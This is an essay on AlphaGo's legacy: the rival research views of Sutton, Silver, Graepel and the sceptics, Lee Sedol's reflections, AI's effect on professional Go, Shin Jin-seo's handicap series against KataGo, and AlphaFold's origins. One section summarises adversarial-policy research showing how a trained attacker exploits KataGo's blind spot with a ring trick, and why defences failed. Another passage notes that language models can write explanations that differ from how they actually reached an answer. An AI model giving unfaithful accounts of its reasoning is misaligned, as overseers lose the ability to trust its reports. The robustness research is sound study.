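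Sutton and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need correcting. For the same reason, they consider synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake".

AlphaGo is a poor example for this version of the view. It did all its learning before the match and kept the same weights through all five games, so it couldn't learn from its defeat in game four. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo's value network on millions of computer-generated games, which worked because Go can be simulated exactly. Sutton can reasonably answer that Go is a tiny world and that these shortcuts won't work in a big one. But then AlphaGo supports learning from experience in general and gives little support to the continual learning that he now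 thinks essential.

Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, traced the company's origins through the British company register. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set it up in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major investment) to date. It aims to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

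Four of the six "cofounders" who joined by September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had helped build AlphaStar, a 2019 program that reached the level of top professionals at the video game *StarCraft II*. The game is closer to ordinary life than Go because players can't see the whole map and have to act in real time, but it still has fixed rules and a winner.

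In Computer Weekly, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as "anti-LLM" (large language model) and its intended products as "superlearners". The deal makes Google, Silver's former employer, a supplier to his new firm. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Ineffable will train its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres.

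The venture capital firm Lightspeed uses Move 37 to make the case for Silver's company, whose seed round it co-led. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) presents Silver's career as the steady removal of human assumptions from AI, and says the move proved that a system could produce knowledge its makers didn't have. That's a fair reading of AlphaGo's later development. But Lightspeed also writes that the move won the match, which it didn't, and an investor has an incentive to overstate the precedent. The size of the seed round shows that investors take Silver's idea seriously, not that the idea works.

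### Graepel: language models lack AlphaGo's search

Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's authors, also thinks that today's language models lack what made AlphaGo work, but he means a different ingredient. He left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and that autumn published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that language models can't reason. On 4 October, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) described the article and the quarrel it caused, under the headline *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), which translates roughly as "AlphaGo core author: ten years on, LLMs still haven't learned the essence of that game's divine move".

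Graepel thinks Move 37 came from AlphaGo's search, and that people misunderstand it when they treat it as a flash of machine intuition. The policy network, which served as AlphaGo's intuition, gave the move a very low probability, but the search selected it anyway. He compares the networks to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, effortless thinking, and the search to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. AlphaGo needed both, because the search could never have handled Go without the networks to narrow it down.

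Graepel sees a language model as a System 1 that developers have pushed to its limit. It repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. He accepts that developers achieved real gains in mathematics and programming by having models write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. But the model produces these steps by the same process of prediction, and nothing separate checks them, whereas AlphaGo's search checked the policy network's suggestions.

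According to 机器之心, scientific reasoning requires three things that language models lack. The first is an explicit record of which hypotheses the system is considering, how confident it is in each, and what remains open. The second is a separation between what the system knows and how it uses that knowledge, since a language model mixes the two in its weights. The third is an accurate account of how the system reached its answer. 机器之心 cites research showing that models often reach an answer one way and then write down a different, plausible-sounding route. This hardly matters in small talk, but when a diagnosis is wrong, a doctor needs to know whether the fault lay in the evidence, an assumption or the inference.

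AlphaGo kept a record of the first kind in its search tree, which contained every line it had considered and its current estimate for each. Graepel wants a general version of this. A language model would suggest steps, such as a calculation, an experiment or a question to ask. A separate judge would rate each step by how much uncertainty it removed and let the system adopt a belief only when the evidence supported it.

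He is building this at a new company, Metis Reasoning, which he launched in London on 20 October with three co-founders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Metis Reasoning* that the company's white paper opens with Move 37 and claims that some problems can't be solved by any amount of scaling, meaning more data, larger models and more computing power. The company has about a dozen staff and is a far smaller venture than Silver's. Piers Ingram, a co-founder, says that in engineering, science, medicine and law the models' arguments "basically can't be trusted".

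Graepel doesn't address the limits of AlphaGo's record. The search tree held the program's estimates, but those estimates came from neural networks that were as hard to inspect as a language model. After AlphaGo's collapse in game four, its engineers could read the estimates but still didn't know the next morning why they had been so wrong. An auditable system of the kind he describes would be just as hard to inspect wherever it relied on a neural network's judgement, including on whether evidence supports a claim.

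David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, objected instead that people also lack an inspectable record of their beliefs, can't separate their knowledge from their reasoning, and make up explanations afterwards. He asked whether he himself could reason by Graepel's standard. Graepel replied that people reason poorly unaided, better with pen and paper, and best when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud answered that language models might then need only similar tools, and wondered whether that was Graepel's plan. It more or less is, so the disagreement is narrower than the article's title suggests. Both seem to accept that a language model inside the right system could reason well. They differ over whether to call the model's own contribution reasoning, and over how much of the system developers have to build by hand.

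Another critic pointed to how much language models already do well. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that they weren't there yet, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods, which might improve, rather than the models' design. When asked why DeepMind hadn't backed the research, Graepel said that the leading laboratories were betting on scaling and that radical ideas are sometimes harder to pursue in a large organisation. Hassabis, though, names AlphaGo's search and planning as one of his three components of AGI. He and Graepel want much the same capability but disagree about whether Google's present approach will produce it.

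### The sceptics: Go was a special case

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, makes technical points that support a more modest view of what AlphaGo started. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) describes AlphaGo as an assembly of "fairly standard pieces", most of which students in an introductory class would recognise. She basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "a very, very simple program" in a documentary about the match.

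AlphaGo's individual components support this. Its networks were convolutional, a type that had recently transformed image recognition, and they processed the board much as they would a small picture. The self-play training used REINFORCE, one of the most basic reinforcement learning methods. Go programs had been using Monte Carlo tree search since the 2000s, including Pachi, which DeepMind used as a benchmark. The new step was combining the learned networks with the search, at a very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering.

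Go was also simpler than its reputation. In principle a computer can solve a game like Go by working backwards from the final positions, choosing the best move on its own turns and assuming the opponent does the same. Computers have solved noughts and crosses and draughts. "The only problem with Go is scale", Dean writes. A game of 150 moves with 250 choices at each gives about 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences. (This is much larger than the 10<sup>170</sup> in Hassabis's essay because he counts positions, and many sequences lead to the same position.) On this account AlphaGo found a good way to approximate a calculation that was already well defined.

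The age of the parts isn't a strong argument by itself. Most inventions combine existing parts, and general-purpose ones should be easier to reuse elsewhere than parts that somebody designed for Go. The sceptical case depends much more on the problem than on the program. Four features of Go made AlphaGo's method possible:

- Both players see the whole position.
- The rules determine exactly what each move does, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly.
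- Every game ends with a clear winner.
- A program can start again as often as it likes, at almost no cost.

Without the last feature, the method becomes impractical. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training. A laboratory that got one result a week would need about 94,000 years to collect as many results, and a thousand such laboratories would still need about 94 years.

Exact rules also make much better training feedback possible, as Eric Jang, an AI researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move, and in the later versions the network learned from each suggestion. Simple reinforcement learning for a language model uses only the final result, which doesn't show which of perhaps 100,000 pieces of text deserve the credit. Jang considers AlphaGo the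 cleanest example of how search, experience and self-play fit together, but his comparison shows how much a learner loses without a reliable way to look ahead.

The record outside games is consistent with a method that transfers but brings smaller gains. According to Dean, MuZero's general approach improved YouTube's video compression and the use of memory on chips by about 4% each, while versions that DeepMind tailored to a single problem brought gains of 5–30%. A 4% saving is worth a great deal at Google's size, but none of these gains resembles the leap from strong amateur to world champion. Dean also doubts that AlphaFold's concepts came from AlphaGo at all.

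Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was sceptical. In a Facebook post in March 2016, while the match was still in the news, he rejected the idea that AI needed no further big breakthroughs. He compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning was only the cherry. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, by which people and animals learn how the world works by observing it, and he said nobody knew how to make machines do that. Language models later learned a great deal from unlabelled text, which partly supports his view, though he doesn't regard them as the answer. In 2026 he praised Graepel's article and said, according to 机器之心, that real reasoning has to involve search and that language models can't do it.

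LeCun wants machines to plan by searching, as AlphaGo did, so he doesn't dismiss what it achieved. But he questions where they will get a model of the world good enough to search in, which AlphaGo already had in the rules of Go.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned the claim that AlphaGo's successors learned from nothing. In a 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that DeepMind had built in a good deal, above all the tree search. People designed the program to consider possible moves, then the replies to them, and compare the results, because they knew this structure suited the problem. Marcus sees AlphaZero as an argument for combining neural networks with methods that people design, nearly the opposite of Sutton's conclusion. Sutton would reply that search is one of his two general methods and contains no knowledge of Go in particular. Both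 descriptions are accurate, but Marcus and Sutton disagree about what counts as human knowledge.

Marcus has also doubted that language models acquire general reasoning through training. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, he discussed Apple's experiments on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The models failed on larger versions of classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus concluded that the models couldn't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training data. The experiments used models from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the article is better evidence of what Marcus thinks than of what AI can do now. The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd test of open-ended thinking,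 because it has exact rules and a clear goal, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve it.

### Where the three views part

Hassabis and Sutton disagree most clearly about the role of human knowledge. Hassabis wants to build on Gemini, which learned mainly from what people have made, while Sutton regards such training as the wrong path. AlphaGo's history seems to favour Sutton, because the version trained without human games became much stronger. But Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch. Even when two programs play at random, they finish the game and one of them wins, so there is a reward to learn from at the start. A program that wrote random symbols would almost never prove anything interesting, so it would have almost no reward to learn from.

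Human text may therefore be necessary at the start in most fields, even if it would hold a system back later. Even AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton cite in their paper as an early success of learning from experience, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians before it generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. On this reading, Silver and Hassabis disagree mostly about how soon and how completely experience should take over. Sutton objects to language models more fundamentally, since he thinks a system that stops learning when people begin to use it is missing something basic.

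Hassabis and the sceptics largely agree about what made Go tractable. He looks for problems with a clear measure of success and either data or a simulator, which is close to Dean's description of the game. They disagree about how many real-world problems meet those criteria. Hassabis can point to protein folding, which looked like messy biology until DeepMind treated it as a prediction problem with a score. Other fields may contain problems that could be reframed in a similar way. A sceptic can answer that someone has to find a suitable framing first, and that there may be none for choosing a research topic or running a hospital. Silver and Sutton propose to widen the range of suitable problems by using real measurements as rewards, but unlike a win at Go, a measurement is usually only a stand-in for what people want.

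Graepel and LeCun raise the question of whether search has to be a separate part of the system, which bears on all three views. AlphaGo's search was a distinct program with its own records, and training never turned the policy network into a substitute for it. A reasoning model can write down an approach, find a flaw, go back and try another, all within one stream of text. Graepel considers this only a longer run of prediction. But if training with rewards makes the model reliably better at choosing which approaches to try and when to abandon them, the text serves some of the same functions as AlphaGo's search tree, and the lack of a separate search program matters less than he thinks.

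## Lee Sedol's view, and human Go since the match

Hassabis, Silver and the sceptics disagree about what AlphaGo started in AI research. Lee is better placed to describe how it changed Go. Professionals have trained with programs far stronger than themselves since about 2017, so there are now years of evidence on what happens to experts after AI surpasses them. Lee's view has moved from grief towards guarded optimism, though what he mentions depends partly on who has invited him.

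### Retirement, and two accounts from 2024

Lee expected to win in 2016 because he had judged AlphaGo by its games from five months earlier. In his memoir, *Counting the Stones of Life*, he recalls thinking it played no better than an amateur in them. He sensed otherwise about ten turns into the first game, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*.

Lee played for three more years and retired in November 2019. A month later he played a three-game farewell match against HanDol, a program made by the South Korean company NHN. He won the first game with a two-stone head start, lost the second on even terms, and lost the third with the same head start as in the first.

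Lee retired because he thought AI was unbeatable and he would always be second best, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*, which draws on his 2024 interview with the New York Times. He had thought of Go as an art and his style as part of his character, and he told the newspaper that losing meant "my entire world was collapsing". He told students and parents at an education fair in Seoul that other people would face the same thing later, and that "it may not be a happy ending". He thought people had already lost much of their awe of originality. He accepted that AI might create new jobs, but advised his 17-year-old daughter to study something AI couldn't easily replace.

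In the same year, Google published a first-person piece by Lee for its Korean anniversary, and its tone is very different. Lee calls himself "quite optimistic" about AI in daily life, provided that people set clear principles for it. He says the match made Go more popular in Korea, and that students can learn far more now that they can study games played by AI. He also credits AlphaGo with creativity. The piece doesn't mention his retirement, and Google's introduction describes him as a professional player, although he had retired more than four years earlier.

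The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can think AI ruined his profession and still hope it will be useful elsewhere. But the Google piece mentions no harm to Lee from the match beyond his four losses.

### What Lee says for Google, and what he says elsewhere

The same difference shows up in 2026. In the quotation that Hassabis published on 10 March, Lee says AlphaGo proved that the AI era wasn't distant but "a reality arriving on our doorstep". He says the "roadmap from the future" was a signal to humanity about how the world would change, but not whether the change was for the better. At Google's event in Seoul on 29 April, he called the match "an incredible stroke of luck" and a turning point in his life. The Asia Business Daily reports that he had been proud of his creative play, and that AlphaGo made him realise how limited his perspective was.

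He was much blunter with MIT Technology Review, which interviewed him for its 2026 feature *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, appears to reproduce the feature. In the interview, Lee complains that Go has become a "mind sport". He learned it as an art, and he doesn't think copying moves from an answer key is art. He used to inspire fans by showing them new ways to play, and he says, "My reason for playing Go has vanished." Since retiring he has designed board games, given talks and taught at a university, partly in search of work where humans still have an advantage.

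Lee also speaks positively about AI outside Google's events. In the same interview, he says he has become more hopeful about Go. He thinks AI might help people play the masterpiece every player dreams of, a close game between equals without a single mistake. In December 2025, he told the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association that AI plays moves without hesitation that Go teachers forbid, and that he had concluded humans were the ones trapped by fixed ideas, The Asia Business Daily reported. He said something similar at Google's event four months later, so the idea probably didn't come from Google.

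On 9 March 2026, at the event held by the start-up Enhans, Lee asked the company's AI agent in ordinary language to make a Go program, which took it about 20 minutes. He played a few moves and said the program felt stronger than AlphaGo and probably beyond any human. Even Lee can't measure a program's strength from a few moves, though, and the demonstration was good publicity for Enhans, which, like Google, has an interest in good news about AI. Korea JoongAng Daily also reports that Lee hopes AI will make Go easier to learn.

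On 6 May Lee Sedol appeared at UNIST, the university where he teaches, with Lee Changho, an older Korean champion. The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* reports that both men stressed the difference between seeing an answer and understanding it. Lee Sedol thinks AI's strength matters less than whether a person can look at its answer and form a new question.

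He gave a less comforting version of this at a business forum on the island of Jeju on 16 July. AlphaGo Master had amazed him in 2017, he said, but when AlphaGo Zero appeared later that year he couldn't even be amazed, because he no longer understood what its moves were for. He thinks people in other industries are now using AI without really understanding it either. *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo* (Jo, 2026) also reports his prediction that AI will create a new "gap society", divided between people who use it well and people who don't.

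In 2024, Lee said that much of people's awe of originality was gone. He was more cheerful about creativity in September 2026, at a talk hosted by a Korean newspaper and the science ministry. After several years of studying AI's moves, he said, players understood them well enough to start playing a distinctly human kind of Go again (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*).

Lee's view does seem to have changed, both at Google's events and elsewhere. Google's events mainly leave out the loss he has described: his collapsing world, his vanished reason to play, and the gap society. The "roadmap" quotation is good evidence that the match convinced Lee, a very well-placed observer, that AI would soon matter outside Go. It doesn't help settle whether Gemini or AlphaFold descends from AlphaGo, because Lee is describing how the match affected him and the public, not how anyone built the later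 systems.

### Did professionals get better?

Lee's claims about Go can be compared with a large study. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, PNAS, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For every move, a superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it would have chosen itself. The smaller the difference, the better the human decision. The program simulated 58 billion positions to make these estimates.

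They also measured novelty. A move counted as novel if it produced a sequence that nobody had played in the earlier games on record.

Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that the quality of human players' decisions stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Novel moves became more common over the same period and became associated with better decisions, which suggests that players were finding good new ideas.

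The comparison had no control group of professionals who didn't use AI, so it can't rule out other causes. Most of them are unlikely, though, because the 66 flat years ended just when strong programs arrived.

The size of the improvement is more doubtful. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues that the study's own data point to a minimal effect on human performance. The objection deserves some weight because, with 5.8 million moves, even a tiny average improvement would count as "significantly better" in the statistical sense.

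Some of the measured improvement probably comes from memorised openings, which still win games but aren't quite what most people would mean by better judgement. Players can learn the openings a program plays most often and reproduce them at the board. Their average move then gets better, even if they judge an unfamiliar position no better than before. Griffin reports many players as saying that the first 50 moves of a game are now often identical to what AI suggests.

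Players' accounts fit this. The Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang says that moves once considered common sense have disappeared. For example, players used to think invading a corner early was a bad exchange, but programs do it readily. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, had to give up much of what her father, also a professional, had taught her. Her screen shows each move's winning chances without explanation, so she says she learns more by developing a gut feeling than by reasoning. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, thinks even the top players haven't worked out the general principles behind AI's moves.

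Minkyu Shin and colleagues found more novelty while fans complain of sameness, and both can be right. The study compares each game with past games, whereas the Chinese champion Ke Jie was comparing players with one another when he said in 2021 that it was painful to watch the same openings over and over. If every professional drops the old openings and learns the same few new ones, play becomes newer and more uniform at once. The study's data end in 2021, so they can't show whether the novelty lasted or whether, as Lee now believes, players later moved on from copying.

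The way people study has changed too, and not everyone likes it. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, one player argues that programs are too strong to be good partners for reviewing a game and can't discuss it afterwards. People use them anyway because the result seems good enough. At this player's school, AI review replaced conversations between players that had been valuable in themselves, a loss that a study of move quality would not measure.

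### Did AI widen the gap between players?

Lee told the Jeju forum that he had expected AI to raise everyone's level and make it impossible for one player to dominate. He now thinks the opposite happened. Top players used and understood AI better, and it became "almost impossible" for lower-ranked players to beat them. In September he said that a player who understood only three out of ten AI moves could be a top player. He compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, to that between "heaven and earth", and said he would need a head start against Shin.

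Shin, nicknamed "Shintelligence", is a good example of someone who has learned from AI. He spends most of his waking hours with KataGo when he is preparing for a match. The Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) found in 2022 that he chose the same move as AI 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. This fits Lee's explanation but doesn't prove it, because stronger players find more good moves and so would agree with a very strong program more often even if they had never studied it.

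Lee's comparison with himself is also weak evidence. He is in his forties and hasn't competed since 2019, so he would probably have fallen behind the world number one even without AI.

"Almost impossible" is also too strong, at least near the top. In April 2025 Shin lost the Maxim Coffee Cup final to Lee Ji-hyun by two games to one (The Asia Business Daily, *Dongseo Food '26th Maxim Coffee Cup Ibsinchoegangjeon', Lee Ji-hyun 9-dan Wins*). A month before Lee Sedol's talk in Jeju, Wang Xinghao won the LG Cup, a major international title, after beating Shin in the semi-final. Wang ranked only fourth in China (Star News Korea, 2026). Lee Sedol might answer that he meant players ranked much lower. A few upsets also can't establish whether upsets have become rarer. That would require comparing how often lower-ranked players won before and after 2017.

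Contrary to Lee, Griffin writes that AI has narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their opening moves. The gains are clearest among women. Nam explains that women used to have little access to the male circles where the strongest players trained, but now anyone can study with a program. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Kim says AI also broke a psychological barrier, because she can now check the games of men who once seemed invincible and see their mistakes.

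Both claims may be partly right. AI has made excellent teaching available to nearly everyone, which narrows the gap in what players know about openings. But if both players get through the opening without a mistake, the game depends on what follows, when there are too many possibilities to memorise. A weaker player used to have some chance of winning with a surprise in the opening. Without that chance, the player who judges middle-game positions better may win more often. This would explain how access could become more equal while results became less equal, though nobody has tested it properly. For now, Lee's claim is a plausible observation from someone who knows the players.

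### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played KataGo in a three-game series in Seoul, losing the first game and winning the other two. The Korea Economic Daily and a publisher of mathematics textbooks organised the series. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though he didn't play it on even terms.

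Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning two black stones were on the board before KataGo's first move. Black moves first in an even game, so this amounts to one extra move. White normally gets points for moving second, called komi (6.5 in Korean even games), but in handicap games White usually gets only half a point, to prevent ties.

The press reports don't give the komi for this series, but it was almost certainly half a point. Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so the komi must have included a half-point. If 6.5 points make up for moving second, then moving first is worth about 6.5 points and a whole extra move about 13. Shin's two stones would therefore be worth about 19.5 points before komi. His lead at the start would have been about 19 points with half a point of komi, but only 13 with the full 6.5. Reports put it at between 17 and 18.5 points, which is closer to 19.

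The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game and then a single 30-second countdown, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and couldn't calculate during his turns. AlphaGo had kept searching during Lee's turns. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. That still allows a long search in 20 seconds, but the program is capable of more.

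| Game | Date | How it went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | An unusual opening by KataGo, then a fight in the centre that Shin lost | KataGo, by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | A long memorised sequence in the opening, then careful defence | Shin, by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Quiet play for territory, with one well-timed attack | Shin, by 11.5 points |

In the first game Shin didn't expect KataGo's opening and said it made his preparation worthless within two moves. He felt like asking to start again. At move 90 he made a slight mistake in pushing forward, and after KataGo's reply he had to kill a white group in the centre but failed. The rules allowed him to resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group, so he had to play on for a while in a hopeless position.

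For the second game he chose the flying knife, a long, well-studied opening that settles much of the board, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) quotes him as saying that the opening went to plan but that at one point in the middle game he thought he was losing. He also avoided fights in the third game until move 80, when he attacked and turned his strong position along the top and in the centre into territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives his estimated chance of winning at the start of that game as 99%.

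That 99% would have been a problem for AlphaGo, whose moves got stranger in game four once its estimated chances had collapsed. KataGo tries to maximise its score as well as its chance of winning, so it can still tell better moves from worse ones when it is far behind, but it might have done better by setting traps. Shin said that AI's weakness was being "too perfect", since it wouldn't gamble on an unlikely move even when it was losing. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, which quotes the remark, adds that KataGo hasn't trained extensively for handicap games. A version with that training might well beat Shin at two stones.

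Live in the Future also calculates that Shin lost all of his lead in the first game, about 13.5 points of it in the second and about 7 in the third. The article suggests that the gap between Shin and KataGo therefore depends heavily on his style of play. That may be true, but these numbers are poor evidence for it. A player who is 15 points ahead is willing to give up three of them to make a group safe, so the final score doesn't measure how well he can play. Three games is also a small sample, as the article acknowledges.

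Shin said he had lost easily when he copied AI's style, because it led to heavy fighting, and he learned that he should build the board in his own way. This matches what Lee would say in September. But Shin also credits KataGo with a large part in his rise to number one, and the flying knife is the kind of opening that players study with a program, so the series doesn't show that studying AI was a mistake.

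The series does show roughly how far apart they are. Under these time limits, the best human player can sometimes beat KataGo with a two-stone head start. This was better than most people expected, since KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at the same handicap, according to Korean press reports cited by 观察者网. But two stones is a large handicap between professionals, and Shin says beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

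Shin may have overtaken the AlphaGo of 2016, though. Before the series he said he could probably beat it by targeting its weaknesses. The earlier estimate that the 2016 version would have needed about three stones against AlphaGo Zero gives this some support. If KataGo is at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero, and Shin needs about two stones against KataGo, he might be stronger than the version that beat Lee. The comparison is rough, because handicaps don't add up exactly and KataGo had so little time to compute its moves. The Korea Baduk Association asked Google DeepMind about a match between Shin and AlphaGo for the anniversary, but the company, which retired AlphaGo in 2017, wouldn't comment.

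### The trick that beat KataGo on even terms

People had already beaten KataGo without a handicap by 2023, using a trick that a computer had found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and training rewarded it for whatever worked. It beat KataGo in nearly every game, even though amateurs could beat it.

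In its best-known method, the attacker gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge group. A competent human would see the danger well before then. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer. A human has therefore beaten a top program on even terms since Lee's win in 2016, although Lee's remains the last such win in an official match.

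KataGo probably had this blind spot because such rings rarely come up when it plays itself, so its tens of millions of games gave it few chances to learn that a large ring can die. AlphaGo's misjudgement after Lee's Move 78 may have had a similar cause. This is a problem for the idea that a program can learn everything it needs from its own experience, because its style of play limits what it experiences.

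KataGo's developers added these positions to its training, which helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: a KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the ring, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

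Those results describe programs from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo's networks have had much more training since. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the networks available in 2026, so it isn't clear whether a newly trained attacker would still beat them. Shin's wins don't help answer this, because he needed a two-stone handicap and avoided complicated fights, while the ring attack depends on drawing KataGo into one.

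## Whether AlphaFold and DeepMind's other science systems descend from AlphaGo

Hassabis's anniversary essay is mostly about science. After discussing AlphaFold, he writes that DeepMind has applied AlphaGo's "groundbreaking approach" to many other areas of science and mathematics.

A later system can be connected to AlphaGo in several ways. It may use a training or search procedure taken from AlphaGo or AlphaZero. It may share only an ingredient with AlphaGo, such as a neural network, that came from earlier research. Or AlphaGo's success may have inspired people to attempt something harder, whatever method they used.

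### AlphaFold 2

Hassabis compares protein folding to Go because both involve a vast number of possibilities. But AlphaFold 2 calculates a protein's structure directly from its sequence (the order of its amino acids) rather than searching through possible shapes.

Much of the information AlphaFold uses comes from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually have somewhat different sequences but nearly the same shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit and a matching mutation in the other can restore it, so the two tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution. A program can compare thousands of related sequences to work out which amino acids are probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

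John Jumper and colleagues described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021. It works in four steps:

1. It looks up related sequences in databases and lines them up. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins.
2. A neural network works on this alignment together with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids, and uses each to update the other. It also pushes the table towards consistency. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
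3. Another part of the network turns the table into a structure by giving each amino acid a position and orientation in space.
4. The program feeds its result back into the network three times to refine it.

At no point does AlphaFold branch into alternative structures and compare them, as a tree search would.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly by supervised learning, using about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory and placed in a public archive. AlphaFold had no opponent and didn't learn by trial and error.

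One part of AlphaFold's training looks a little like self-play. DeepMind used a trained version of AlphaFold to predict structures for about 350,000 protein sequences with unknown structures, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on them along with the known structures. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output, but it first improved that output through search, which AlphaFold didn't have. The new AlphaFold network benefited because it had to predict the same structures from less information than the first network had.

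News reports sometimes misstate how AlphaFold relates to AlphaGo. For example, *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026) says DeepMind produced AlphaFold by extending AlphaGo's core logic of self-play to science. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind draws a subtler connection in the interview *AlphaFold Changed Science. After 5 Years, It's Still Evolving*. He says AlphaGo proved that neural networks combined with planning and search could master very complex systems, and that protein folding "had those same characteristics". That may be true of protein folding, but DeepMind solved it without the planning and search.

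AlphaFold builds mostly on earlier work in biology. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* credits the group of Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, with pioneering methods that helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold. Marks's group was among those that showed how to predict protein structures from coevolution. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, by couteiral, argues that systems like AlphaFold have largely learned the family relationships between proteins, even though they seem to have learned the physics of molecules.

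In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind test in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of an atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. John Moult, who co-founded the test, said the problem was "largely solved", meaning the prediction of a single structure from a sequence. He told Scientific American that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them.

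Moult also thinks DeepMind chose the problem because success would be easy to measure, so the team could "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves" that they had succeeded. Hassabis had a similar reason for working on Go. DeepMind seems to have chosen problems the same way it did for AlphaGo, though it didn't reuse AlphaGo's method.

### Did the win lead DeepMind to proteins?

Hassabis also writes that he knew the technology was ready for science "the moment we won the match in Seoul". This claim is about his confidence and doesn't depend on AlphaFold's design. A ten-year-old memory in an essay celebrating the anniversary isn't strong evidence by itself.

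A better record comes from a film crew that was following the team in Seoul in March 2016. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that the crew had recorded Hassabis telling David Silver he was sure they could solve protein folding. Hassabis said he had thought so before, but now they definitely could.

The conversation supports his account but also shows that the idea predates the match. In January 2016, when he announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Hassabis wrote that he hoped to apply its methods to problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. The win in Seoul seems to have strengthened that plan.

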